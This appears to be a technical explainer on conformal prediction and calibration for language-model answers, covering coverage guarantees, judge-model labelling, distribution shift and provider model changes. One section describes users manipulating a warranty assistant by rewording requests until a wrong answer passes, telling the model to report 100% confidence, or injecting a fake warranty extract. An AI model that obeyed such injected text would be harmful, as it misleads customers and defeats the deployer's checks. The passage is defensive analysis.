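No useful method can guarantee its stated coverage for each individual question without assumptions about the distribution of questions and answers, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. They credit the result to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014). When the answers are numbers, a method with this guarantee must return intervals of infinite expected length, except for questions that have a real chance of recurring in exactly the same form.

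The reason is that no calibration set can rule out a rare exception. For any question $x$ and any answer $y$, however absurd, we can imagine a second world identical to the real one except in a tiny region around $x$, where $y$ is correct. If one question in a million falls in that region, there is a 99.95% chance that 500 calibration questions all miss it. The method then has the same data in both worlds, so it returns the same set for $x$. Since the guarantee must hold in the second world too, that set has to include $y$ about 90% of the time. The same is true of every other answer, so with three possible verdicts, the sets would contain about 2.7 of them on average, as many as if the firm had scored the verdicts with random numbers.

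Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the questions. The firm can meet it by aiming for 99% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of it. Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better if it has to protect every conceivable group of that size. A language model often can't reach 99%, because for more than 1% of questions none of its samples is correct.

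Assumptions can get around the impossibility. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several compromises, including an approximate guarantee that holds if the scores follow a mixture of distributions. The firm would then rely on an assumption that it may not be able to confirm from its data.

### Groups that the deployer names in advance

A deployer can protect groups it chooses beforehand. The simplest way is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group, which statisticians call *Mondrian* conformal prediction. In the example above, the firm would use its 400 easy calibration questions for one threshold and its 100 hard ones for another. Coverage would rise from 70% to 90% on hard questions, whose sets would get longer, and fall from 95% to 90% on easy ones, whose sets would get shorter. When Noh and colleagues used separate thresholds for the three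 risk groups, the share of answers with only true claims was 79% or 80% in each group.

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires more checked questions. If the firm divides 500 questions equally among ten product groups, each threshold is set using only 50. The standard deviation of a group's coverage across calibration sets is then about 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a single threshold based on all 500. Matching that precision in every group would take 5,000 checked questions.

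With too few labels, setting a separate threshold for each group can widen the differences in coverage between groups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) divided survey respondents into 12 groups by race and education. With a single threshold and a 90% target, average coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% across the groups. Separate thresholds increased these differences for one of the prediction models, because thresholds based on few respondents were too sensitive to chance patterns in those respondents' scores.

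Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, developed a method that also allows overlapping groups. They start from the fact that exact coverage for every individual question is equivalent to

$$E\bigl[f(X)\,\bigl(\mathbb{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\bigr)\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } f.$$

Each $f$ is a way of weighting the questions. Giving every question a weight of 1 produces the ordinary average guarantee. Giving oven questions a weight of 1 and all others 0 produces a guarantee for oven questions. No method can guarantee the equation for every $f$, so the deployer chooses a limited family, built from features such as the product or the length of the message. The method makes the threshold a weighted sum of these features and fits it to the calibration scores, with the new question included. Coverage is then at least $1-\alpha$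 under every non-negative weighting in the family, including those that represent a change in the mix of questions.

A richer family makes the sets longer. For a collection of $m$ groups, and scores that vary continuously, coverage in a group $G$ is between

$$1-\alpha \quad \text{and} \quad 1-\alpha+\frac{m}{(n+1)\,P(X \in G)}.$$

With ten groups and 500 calibration questions, the second term is ten percentage points for a group that makes up 20% of the questions. The firm could get nearly 100% coverage, and correspondingly large sets, where it wanted 90%. To keep the excess below two points for a group with 5% of the questions, it would need about 10,000 labels. Gibbs and colleagues also give a randomised version that has exactly 90% coverage on average. But if the family has more features than there are calibration questions, the fit can match any score and the sets contain every possible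 answer.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applied this approach to answers sampled from Llama 3 8B. A separate verifier model scored the answers. The threshold depended on the question's apparent difficulty, estimated from those scores and, on TriviaQA, also from how varied the answers were. The table compares this method with two simpler rules, at a 95% target on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and an 80% target on TriviaQA.

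| Rule | GSM8K: overall | Worst fifth | Answers per set | TriviaQA: overall | Worse of two groups | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of top-ranked answers for every question | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 | 81.6% | 69.7% | 1.75 |
| One score threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 | 80.0% | 65.1% | 1.43 |
| Threshold that varies with difficulty | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 | 80.1% | 76.3% | 1.72 |

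The varying threshold gave the best coverage on the hardest questions, but it still fell short of the target. On GSM8K, this is partly because the guarantee covers smooth weightings by difficulty, which don't include each fifth of the questions separately. The simplest rule, returning only the top-ranked answer, did surprisingly well there, with higher coverage and far smaller sets than the single threshold. This is probably because every answer to a hard question scored badly, so the single threshold often left the set empty. A deployer should try the simple rule before building a more elaborate one.

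The family also has to include the right features. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that deployers rarely know beforehand which kinds of shift to expect. *TabReliBench* (2026) tested several adaptive corrections on tabular data, and none consistently repaired coverage in the regions where it was worst.

### When a model marks the answers

The calculations so far assume that the firm's staff mark every calibration answer correctly. For free-text answers, deployers often use a judge model instead, and the guarantee then applies to the judge's verdicts.

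Suppose a judge approves every right answer but also 20% of wrong ones, and the firm calibrates until the judge finds an acceptable answer in 90% of sets. If each set has one answer and true coverage is $c$, then

$$c + 0.2\,(1-c) = 0.90,$$

which gives $c = 87.5\%$. Longer sets give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If each failed set contains three wrong answers and the judge errs on them independently, it approves at least one in 49% of those sets. True coverage is then only 80.5%.

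The firm can correct for this if its staff also check some of the answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a formula that links the true error rate $r$ to the rate $r_J$ that the judge reports:

$$r_J = u + (t-u)\,r.$$

Here $t$ is the share of wrong answers the judge flags, and $u$ is the share of right answers it flags. The firm estimates both from the answers its staff have checked, then solves for $r$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same kind of correction, and its margin of error accounts for the sizes of both the judged set and the human-checked set.

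Feng and colleagues use the formula to test whether the true error rate is below a limit. Suppose staff check 500 delivered answers and find 50 wrong. The judge flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 18 of the 450 correct ones, so $t = 0.80$ and $u = 0.04$. The judge also marks 10,000 more answers, which staff have not checked. A true error rate of 10% corresponds to a reported rate of 0.04 + 0.76 × 0.10 = 11.6%. To be 95% sure the true rate is below 10%, the firm needs a reported rate below about 9.9%, which corresponds to a true rate of 7.7%.

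That is hardly better than using the 500 human labels alone, which would let the firm certify the same limit with 38 errors, or 7.6%. Most of the margin comes from uncertainty about $t$ and $u$. If the firm knew both exactly, it could certify the limit at a true rate of 9.3%. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in their experiments and derived conditions under which the judge helps.

*Prediction-powered inference* gets more out of the same judge. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, use it to calibrate thresholds with a few true labels and many labels from a model. The estimate is

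$$\hat r = \tilde r_N + (r_n - \tilde r_n),$$

where $\tilde r_N$ is the judge's error rate on the $N$ answers that only it has marked, $r_n$ is the human error rate on the $n$ checked answers, and $\tilde r_n$ is the judge's rate on those same $n$. If the judge flags 12.0% of the 10,000 answers, the estimate is 12.0 + (10.0 − 11.6) = 10.4%. The correction in brackets cancels the judge's bias on average, however inaccurate it is. In this example the standard error falls from 1.34 to 1.10 percentage points, as if staff had checked about 740 answers instead of 500. At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices used above, the 10,000 verdicts would cost about $330, while 240 more employee checks would cost €1,200.

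These corrections need human-checked answers that represent the ones the judge marks alone, so the firm should pick them at random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested random human audits with several judges that all failed together on about 8% of cases. The results stayed valid because the audits were randomly selected, and the judges' quality affected only how many human labels were needed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adding more judges can replace human checks only under further assumptions, such as that the judges' errors are independent once the true verdict is known. Judges that all read the same outdated warranty terms would violate this assumption.

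The firm also can't assume that a judge's error rates on one model's answers apply to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing a judge's calibration across models without a specific justification. Staff make mistakes too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a correction based on their labels measures agreement with the staff, which may differ from the truth.

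### Using the same calibration data twice

The split conformal theorem requires the deployer to fix the score before calibrating. A firm breaks this condition if it tries several scores on its 500 questions, keeps the one that gives the shortest sets, and calibrates on the same questions. The chosen score may have done well partly by chance, in which case its threshold will be too strict for new questions.

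The danger is easiest to calculate for hypothesis tests. Suppose the firm tests 20 scores at the 5% level, and none of them meets its error limit. If each has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Scores computed on the same questions usually give similar results, so the actual probability would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

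Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, reused data in this way. They tried five temperatures for rescaling a small model's token probabilities and used the calibration set to choose the one that gave the smallest prediction sets while keeping coverage close to 90%. Measured coverage was 89.7%, so reuse did no visible harm. It could do little harm with thousands of calibration questions and only five options. A firm that uses 500 questions to choose among dozens of combinations of prompts, signals and judges is much more likely to pick one that looks good only by chance.

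The firm can avoid the problem by choosing the score on separate questions, but this leaves fewer for calibration. It doesn't need this split if it chooses only the threshold and uses fixed-sequence testing.

### Many steps in a row

A guarantee for one step doesn't carry over to a task with many steps. If an agent takes 20 independent steps and gets each right 95% of the time, it gets all of them right with probability

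$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

If errors at different steps are independent, a model has to get each step right about 99.5% of the time to complete 90% of 20-step tasks without an error. If they aren't independent, 95% accuracy per step is compatible with any success rate from 0%, when no two errors occur in the same task, to 95%, when the errors always occur together. Limiting the error rate of each step to 0.5% guarantees a success rate of at least 90% in either case, because the 20 error rates add up to at most 10%. But a conformal threshold at that level needs at least 199 calibration examples for each type of step, and the model may not be able to reach that error rate at all.

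Earlier steps can also change the cases that later steps receive. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) examined language models that answer over several rounds under pressure from other answers. With a 90% target, coverage was 90.0% in the first round but fell to 73.9% when the other answers were unanimously wrong. With a 95% target, it fell from 95.0% to 86.4%. The users and models stayed the same, but the text the models read before answering changed.

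The firm can avoid both problems by calibrating on whole tasks. Staff would check whether each completed refund was correct, and the firm would choose a threshold for a score for the entire run. Noh and colleagues do something similar for claims. Their filter ranks the claims by estimated probability and adds them while the product of the probabilities stays above a calibrated threshold. For the dishwasher answer, the product is 0.90 after two claims, 0.79 after three and 0.59 after four, so a threshold of 0.75 would keep three. The guarantee doesn't require the claims to be independent, because the firm calibrates the threshold on whole answers. But a task with 20 steps then provides only one label.

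### What an average is worth

Defenders of these methods accept that the guarantee is an average, but reply that an average the deployer can check still offers more than a raw confidence score. No procedure ensured that the warranty model's "95%" was accurate, and 15% of the answers given that score were wrong. A conformal threshold with a 90% target can be tested on new questions. If the firm calibrates on 500 questions and checks 500 new ones, then 95% of the time it should find between about 31 and 69 sets without a correct answer. If it finds 90, it knows that an assumption has failed.

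This reply is convincing for the firm, which pays for errors across all its customers and can budget for an average. It is much weaker for the customer with a hard question, who bears the 30% risk alone. The firm can narrow the difference by reporting coverage separately for each group that has enough checked answers. In the 80/20 example, counting 100 hard questions separately would be enough to show their 70% coverage, with a margin of error of about nine points.

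## What happens to the guarantees when users' questions change?

A new product, a price rise or a news story can change what customers ask from one day to the next. All the guarantees described so far assume that live questions resemble the calibration set. When they don't, the firm needs to know how far its error rate can rise and whether it can adjust the outside layer without starting again.

### New questions or new right answers

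Suppose the firm runs a promotion on ovens. Customers then ask more about ovens, but the right answer to each question stays the same. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. If a new consumer law instead makes labour free during the first three years, customers may ask the same questions as before, but some answers that were right become wrong. This is called *concept shift*.

The firm can detect the oven promotion by reading incoming messages, but not the new law, because the messages look the same and the model may repeat its old answer just as confidently. Only newly checked answers would reveal the problem. Changes on the provider's side are just as hard to detect from the messages. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that a different temperature or numerical precision can break a conformal guarantee even when the questions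 stay the same.

Covariate shift can also spoil a corrected probability. The firm's corrected confidence of 75% for delivery answers marked 95% came from 500 domestic orders (90% right) and 300 international ones (50% right). If the two numbers of orders swap, the share of right answers becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 300 + 0.5 \times 500}{800} = 65\%,$$

although the model is as reliable as before on each kind of order. Separate maps for domestic and international orders would have stayed accurate.

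### Two bounds on the damage

Let $P$ be the distribution of the cases the firm calibrated on, and $Q$ the distribution of the cases it now receives. A case includes the question, its correct answer and the model's samples, so the bounds apply to both kinds of shift. Let $A$ be the event that a prediction set contains no correct answer. If the error target is $\alpha$, then $P(A)$ is at most $\alpha$ on average over calibration sets.

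The *total variation distance* $d$ between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one event. Since $A$ is an event,

$$Q(A) \le P(A) + d \le \alpha + d.$$

Coverage therefore falls by at most the distance $d$. With a target error rate of 10% and a distance of 0.2, it can't drop below 70%. In the worst case, the change replaces a fifth of the cases, all previously covered by the sets, with cases the sets miss.

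The *density ratio* compares how common each kind of case is now with how common it was during calibration. If no kind of case has become more than $\rho$ times as common, then

$$Q(A) = \int_A \frac{dQ}{dP}\, dP \le \rho\, P(A) \le \rho\,\alpha,$$

a short proof given by Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*. With a 10% target and a largest ratio of 3, the error rate is at most 30%, so the floor is again 70%.

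A stricter target improves the ratio bound more than the distance bound. If the firm calibrates for a 1% error rate, coverage can still fall to 79% at a distance of 0.2, but it stays at 97% or above at a ratio of 3. So a firm that could rule out ratios above 3 could keep coverage at 90% or above by calibrating for a 3.3% error rate, provided its samples contain a correct answer often enough.

Actual losses are usually smaller than these worst cases. In the earlier example, if hard questions rise from 20% to 50%, coverage drops to 82.5%, while the distance bound allows a drop to 60% and the ratio bound a drop to 75%. For selective prediction, the firm has to apply the bounds to the answers it delivers, and the mix of those answers can change more than the mix of questions.

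Fayyazi and colleagues tested the ratio bound on LLaMA-2-13B using COFT, their method for reducing social bias by restricting which token the model may produce next. They set a coverage target of 90%, meaning that the permitted tokens should include the correct one 90% of the time. Coverage was 91% on prompts like those used for calibration, 88% on prompts in a different style and 87% on prompts about different topics. They estimated the largest ratios at 1.3 for style and 1.4 for topic, which give minimum coverage of 87% and 86%, so both results satisfy the bound.

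Kotla and Kotla found a similarly small loss of coverage when predicting Gemma 2B's next tokens. A threshold set on SQuAD covered 88.4% of cases from Wikipedia articles, with sets that averaged 6.7 tokens. Recalibrating on Wikipedia text raised coverage to 90.1% and reduced the average to 5.9 tokens. Both experiments need token probabilities. Many next tokens are also easy to predict whatever the subject, so coverage could fall much more for whole answers about an unfamiliar product.

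### Why text rarely allows the calculation

The firm would struggle to find either $d$ or $\rho$ for its own customers. Almost every message is worded differently, so old and new messages show hardly any overlap when directly compared, even if nothing has changed. The distance also depends on the correct answers to the new questions, which the firm doesn't have yet.

The firm can use a classifier to show that its questions have changed a lot, but not that they have changed only a little. It trains the classifier to tell old messages from new ones, then tests it on equal numbers of each. If the classifier is right 60% of the time in the long run, the distance is at least 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. If it does no better than chance, the distance may still be large, because a better classifier might have found the difference.

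The density ratio can also be infinite, and the bound then provides no guarantee. This happens if the firm starts selling electric bicycles and no calibration question mentions one. An estimated ratio of 1.4 is therefore hard to trust after a change of topic.

Checking new answers is more useful than estimating either quantity. Suppose staff check the prediction sets for 100 recent questions, at a cost of €500. If the guarantee still holds, they should find about ten sets without a correct answer. If they find 17 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

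### Giving old questions new weights

When the mix of questions changes but the right answers don't, the firm can reuse its calibration set by giving more weight to the questions that have become more common. Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas introduced this method, *weighted conformal prediction*, in 2019. Each calibration question $X_i$ gets the weight $r_i = r(X_i)$, its density ratio, and the new question $x$ gets $r(x)$. The threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

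$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i \le t} r_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j + r(x)} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose 300 of the firm's 500 calibration questions are about dishwashers and 200 are about ovens, but ovens now account for 70% of users' questions. The share of dishwasher questions has fallen from 60% to 30%, so each gets a weight of 0.5. The share of oven questions has risen from 40% to 70%, so each gets a weight of 1.75. The original threshold covered 285 dishwasher questions and 166 oven questions, about 90% of the total. It would cover about 87% of the new mix.

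For a new oven question, the weights add up to 150 + 350 + 1.75 = 501.75, and the threshold has to cover 90% of that, or 451.6. The firm raises the threshold until it covers, say, 290 dishwasher questions and 176 oven questions, which have a combined weight of 453. The sets get longer, and coverage returns to 90% on average.

Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. Its *effective sample size* is

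$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i r_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2},$$

which is about 364 here, so the firm has lost more than a quarter of its 500 questions.

Most changes in text are harder to count than a change in the product mix. The usual way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to distinguish old questions from new ones and convert its probabilities into ratios. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that this fails on raw prompts because they vary in too many ways for a reliable estimate, and because the new question's own weight can dwarf all the others. When that happens, the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every possible answer.

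Lin and colleagues' method converts each prompt to an embedding of 384 numbers and trains the classifier on those. It replaces the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so that one unusual question can't make the threshold infinite. The result no longer has an exact 90% guarantee, but they prove that the shortfall is small when prompts with similar embeddings have similar distributions of nonconformity scores. A deployer can't verify that condition without answers from the new domain.

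The experiment tested the weighted method on 272 pairs of subjects drawn from 17 MMLU subjects, calibrating on one subject in each pair and testing on the other. With ordinary conformal prediction and a 90% target, coverage fell well below the target on some pairs for each of the 16 open models, and on more than half the pairs for several of them. The weighted method raised median coverage for every model, with a modest increase in set size. It helped most where ordinary coverage was worst and changed little where coverage was already adequate.

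These were multiple-choice questions, and the models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are now old. Another limitation is that the method's threshold depends only on the relative sizes of the calibration weights. If questions about electric bicycles are equally unlike everything in the calibration set, all the weights are tiny but equal, so the firm gets the ordinary threshold with no warning that it is unsuitable.

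### Following a moving target

A deployer can also choose the weights by hand. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani analysed this approach in 2023 for data that drift over time. The deployer fixes a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case, usually lower for older ones, and gives the new case a weight of 1. Coverage is then at least

$$1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}\, d_i,$$

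where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all the cases and the distribution after case $i$ and the new case trade places. An old case from a very different period has a large $d_i$, but does little harm if its weight is small.

Suppose the firm multiplies the weight by 0.99 for each step back in its list of 500 checked questions. The latest 100 questions then carry 64% of the calibration weight, and the effective sample size is just under 200. The threshold adapts to recent changes, including changes in the right answers, but becomes less precise. The firm can't use the formula to choose how fast the weights should decay because it can't observe the $d_i$. Lin and colleagues describe the choice as an open problem.

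*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the error target after each answer. Let $\alpha_t$ be the target used for question $t$, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set contained no correct answer and 0 if it did. The next target is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ controls the size of the adjustments. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers the target by 0.009, which makes later sets longer. Each success raises it by 0.001, which makes them shorter. Nine successes therefore offset one miss.

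Adding up the updates over $T$ questions gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The target can't fall far below zero, because at zero or below the set contains every possible answer and so must include the right one. In this example, the target never goes below −0.009. If the target starts at 0.1, the average error rate over 1,000 questions is at most 0.1 + 0.109/10, or about 11.1%. The proof uses only arithmetic, so the result holds however the questions or the right answers change.

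The firm can't return every possible free-text answer, so it would have to hand the question to an employee whenever the rule calls for an unlimited set. The guarantee is also an average over time, so the firm can meet it with many misses in one week and many handovers in the next.

The main obstacle is that the update requires checking every answer, and a firm that does this has little need for an automatic system. The firm could instead check a random tenth of the answers and update only after those. Over 1,000 questions, this would give 100 updates and loosen the bound on the audited error rate to 20.9%. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.05 would tighten the bound to 12.9%, but each miss would move the target by 4.5 percentage points, so the sets would vary much more in length. Customer complaints also provide free feedback, but they leave out wrong answers that customers believe.

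### Learning from other domains

A deployer can prepare for unfamiliar questions by studying how the model fails on other kinds. In *Selective Question Answering Under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a model on one reading-comprehension dataset and tested it on a mixture of that dataset and others. The model's probabilities were too high on unfamiliar questions. With a threshold on those probabilities, the system could answer 48% of questions at 80% accuracy. Training a separate calibrator to predict the model's errors, using some questions from outside the original dataset, raised this to 56% at the same accuracy, even though those outside questions came from a different domain than the test questions.

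*Few-shot recalibration* makes a new correction for each new mix of questions. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) mixed questions with known answers from many subjects in random proportions, such as 80% algebra and 20% virology, to make 20,000 groups. For each group, they computed how accurate the model's answers were above each confidence level. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict these accuracies from 20 of the group's questions, without their answers. The training penalised overestimates of accuracy more heavily than underestimates.

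The table gives their results for PaLM 2-Large on MMLU, where they aimed to choose a threshold above which at least 90% of answers were right.

| How the threshold was chosen | Groups that met the target | Right answers above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One curve for all subjects | 64% | 88% |
| Curve from 20 checked answers in the group | 47% | 86% |
| Predicted from 20 unchecked questions | 85% | 80% |

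The predicted curves did better than curves drawn from 20 checked answers because 20 answers are too few to draw a good curve, while 20 questions are often enough to identify the subjects. On another dataset, the predicted curves had a success rate of 74% in combinations of text type and language absent from training, compared with 63% for a single curve.

These 2024 results come from multiple-choice questions and use token probabilities as the signal. A deployer could train the same kind of predictor on stated confidence, but stated values that cluster around 95% would leave few usable thresholds. Training would also require checked answers from many subjects. Because the predictor takes only the questions as input, it can't detect that the right answers have changed.

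The remedies differ most in what they require from the new period.

| Method | What the deployer needs from the new period | Token probabilities | Can it respond to new right answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | Questions | Not required | No |
| Weighting by embeddings (Lin and colleagues) | A batch of questions | Used in the tests, but replaceable | No |
| Weights that decay with age | Recent checked answers | Not required | Gradually |
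| Adaptive conformal inference | A verdict after each update | Not required | Yes |
| Few-shot recalibration | About 20 questions | Used in the tests | No |

### Which signals carry over

The choice of signal also affects how much a change in questions hurts. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared several signals on open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their method needs no checked answers. The model answers each calibration question twice, and the method records whether the two answers match. It then fits a map from a confidence score to the match rate, which stands in for accuracy. The score can be the model's token probabilities or the output of a small predictor trained on earlier matches. After calibration, the model answers each question only once.

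The table compares ECE when the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset with ECE when they came from different datasets. The mathematics datasets were GSM8K and PolyMath, and the factual ones were SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions.

| Signal | Mathematics: same dataset | Mathematics: different dataset | Factual: same dataset | Factual: different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 |
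| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Predictor of matching answers, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 further samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

Correcting token probabilities worked very well on familiar mathematics questions, but on the other mathematics dataset it raised the ECE from 0.101 to 0.140. Applying an old correction map to new questions can therefore be worse than applying none. On factual questions, the old map still helped because the raw probabilities were so far off.

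Stated confidence, raw token probability and agreement hardly change between columns because none of them uses calibration questions. Only agreement was reasonably accurate, since it measures how much the model's answers to each question vary. It did much better here than Jawad and Caragea found for Qwen3 8B, probably because answers to open questions can vary more than labels can. Even so, its ECE on factual questions was 0.14 because the models often repeated wrong answers.

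Measuring agreement across 100 samples would cost $6.40 per question at the price used above for Claude Fable 5.2, about as much as a check by an employee.

The predictor of matching answers was the best option with a single answer per question. It also worked well when Zollo and colleagues calibrated on some of PolyMath's languages and tested on others, such as calibrating on Romance languages and testing on the rest. Its ECE averaged 0.076, compared with 0.135 for uncorrected token probabilities and 0.175 for stated confidence. But this predictor uses the model's internal activity, which a deployer can't access. A version that uses embeddings from a small outside model performed almost identically when the questions came from the same dataset, and both versions averaged an ECE of 0.083. A deployer would need to test whether the outside-model version also works well on new kinds of questions.

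### Users who look for failures

Some users change their questions on purpose. A customer who wants written confirmation of a free repair can reword the request until the model agrees. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes the filter, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. The customer can then post the successful wording online, where hundreds of others can copy it.

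Kotla and Kotla note that adversarial inputs violate exchangeability. The density ratio bound doesn't help, because the attacker asks only questions from the small part of the distribution where the system fails. Weighting old questions doesn't help either, because the attacker can search again whenever the threshold changes. Chen and colleagues showed how quickly a claim filter can fail when tested on convincing false claims chosen to score well.

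The long-run bound of adaptive conformal inference holds even against an attacker, but a few people could keep the automatic service switched off for everyone, including honest customers. With the settings above, 12 misses in a row push the target from 0.1 to below zero, and the firm then has to hand every question to its staff. It takes 108 successes to bring the target back to 0.1.

An attacker can also manipulate the confidence signal by telling the model to report 100% confidence, or by including a false "extract" from the warranty that makes all ten samples agree. A judge that reads the same message may accept the extract too. A program that looks up the product in the firm's database is harder to manipulate, because the customer can't edit it.

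The firm can limit the effect of repeated attempts by treating all of a customer's messages about one repair as a single case, both in calibration and in use. The error rate is then the share of cases with at least one wrong answer, so rewording a question no longer gives the customer another 10% chance of an error that the guarantee doesn't count. But the calibration set would have to include customers who try new wordings as persistently as the attackers do, and the firm's past customers probably weren't that persistent.

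## What happens to the guarantees when the provider changes the model?

An outside layer can fail even when customers keep asking the same questions, because its scores come from a model that the deployer doesn't control. Suppose the warranty firm delivers an answer only if at least nine of ten samples agree on it, and 5% of the answers that pass are wrong. The provider then updates the model, and the new version's samples agree with each other more often. Wrong answers that used to appear in seven of the ten samples now appear in all ten, so more of them reach customers, although the questions, the right answers and the threshold haven't changed.

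Let $F_c$ be the distribution of the correct answers' scores when the model runs in configuration $c$, which includes its weights, its sampling settings and the software around it. The split conformal theorem assumes that scores are exchangeable, which requires them all to have the same distribution, so its proof no longer applies if $F_c$ differs between calibration and use. In the most extreme case, every calibration score is 0 and every live score is 1, so the threshold is 0 and no set contains a correct answer. A change can also lower the scores, which keeps coverage above the target but makes the sets larger than necessary.

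### New versions and retirements

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. A developer who used the plain name "gpt-4" moved to the June version without changing any code.

A deployer can avoid such moves by *pinning* a version, that is, requesting a name that always refers to the same weights. Anthropic treats each current model ID, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, as a fixed snapshot. OpenAI lists dated names for many earlier models, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, but only undated names for the GPT-6 family. A deployer can't tell from an undated name whether the weights are fixed.

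Pinning lasts only until the provider retires the model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule. Specialised variants get three months, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI is shutting down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, six months after announcing it. According to its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and requests to a model fail once it is retired.

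A failed request at least alerts the deployer that the model has changed, but a reseller may hide the change for a while. When one of its partners retires a model at short notice, Databricks temporarily redirects requests to a similar version with the same price and a compatible interface. The deployer's code keeps working, but the existing calibration may not hold for the new version.

### Changed defaults and fallback models

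Results can also change when a setting that the request omits has a different default in the new model. Claude Opus 5.5 uses medium reasoning effort by default, while Claude Fable 5.2 uses high. If the firm switches models and its code doesn't specify the effort, the request still succeeds, and Anthropic warns that the change shows up only in cost, latency and results. The firm should set the effort explicitly so it knows which setting its calibration applies to.

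Sometimes a different model answers the request. Several Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how the API can then send it to another model. This fallback is off by default on the API. For Claude Fable 5.2, the permitted substitutes are the older models Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. After a switch, the API usually sends the rest of the conversation to the substitute for about an hour. The response includes the name of the model that answered, so the firm can record it.

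If 2% of questions go to the substitute, the distance bound described earlier implies that overall coverage falls by at most two percentage points. But coverage on those 2% could be anything, because the firm has never calibrated on the substitute's answers.

Refusals cause a different problem when there is no substitute, because they arrive as successful responses and a firm that monitors only error codes will miss them. The layer's own prompts can also trigger refusals. For example, Anthropic's classifiers may decline a prompt that asks the model to write out its internal reasoning, as a deployer's request for a confidence rating might.

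### Changes in how a model is served

The provider can change the system that runs a model even if the weights stay fixed. *Quantization*, for example, stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, which slightly alters the model's calculations. Anthropic notes that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under the same model ID, and that these changes occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

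*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak, and that nobody found them for weeks. The paper also reports a test that monitored 53 API endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. One of these matches a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters.

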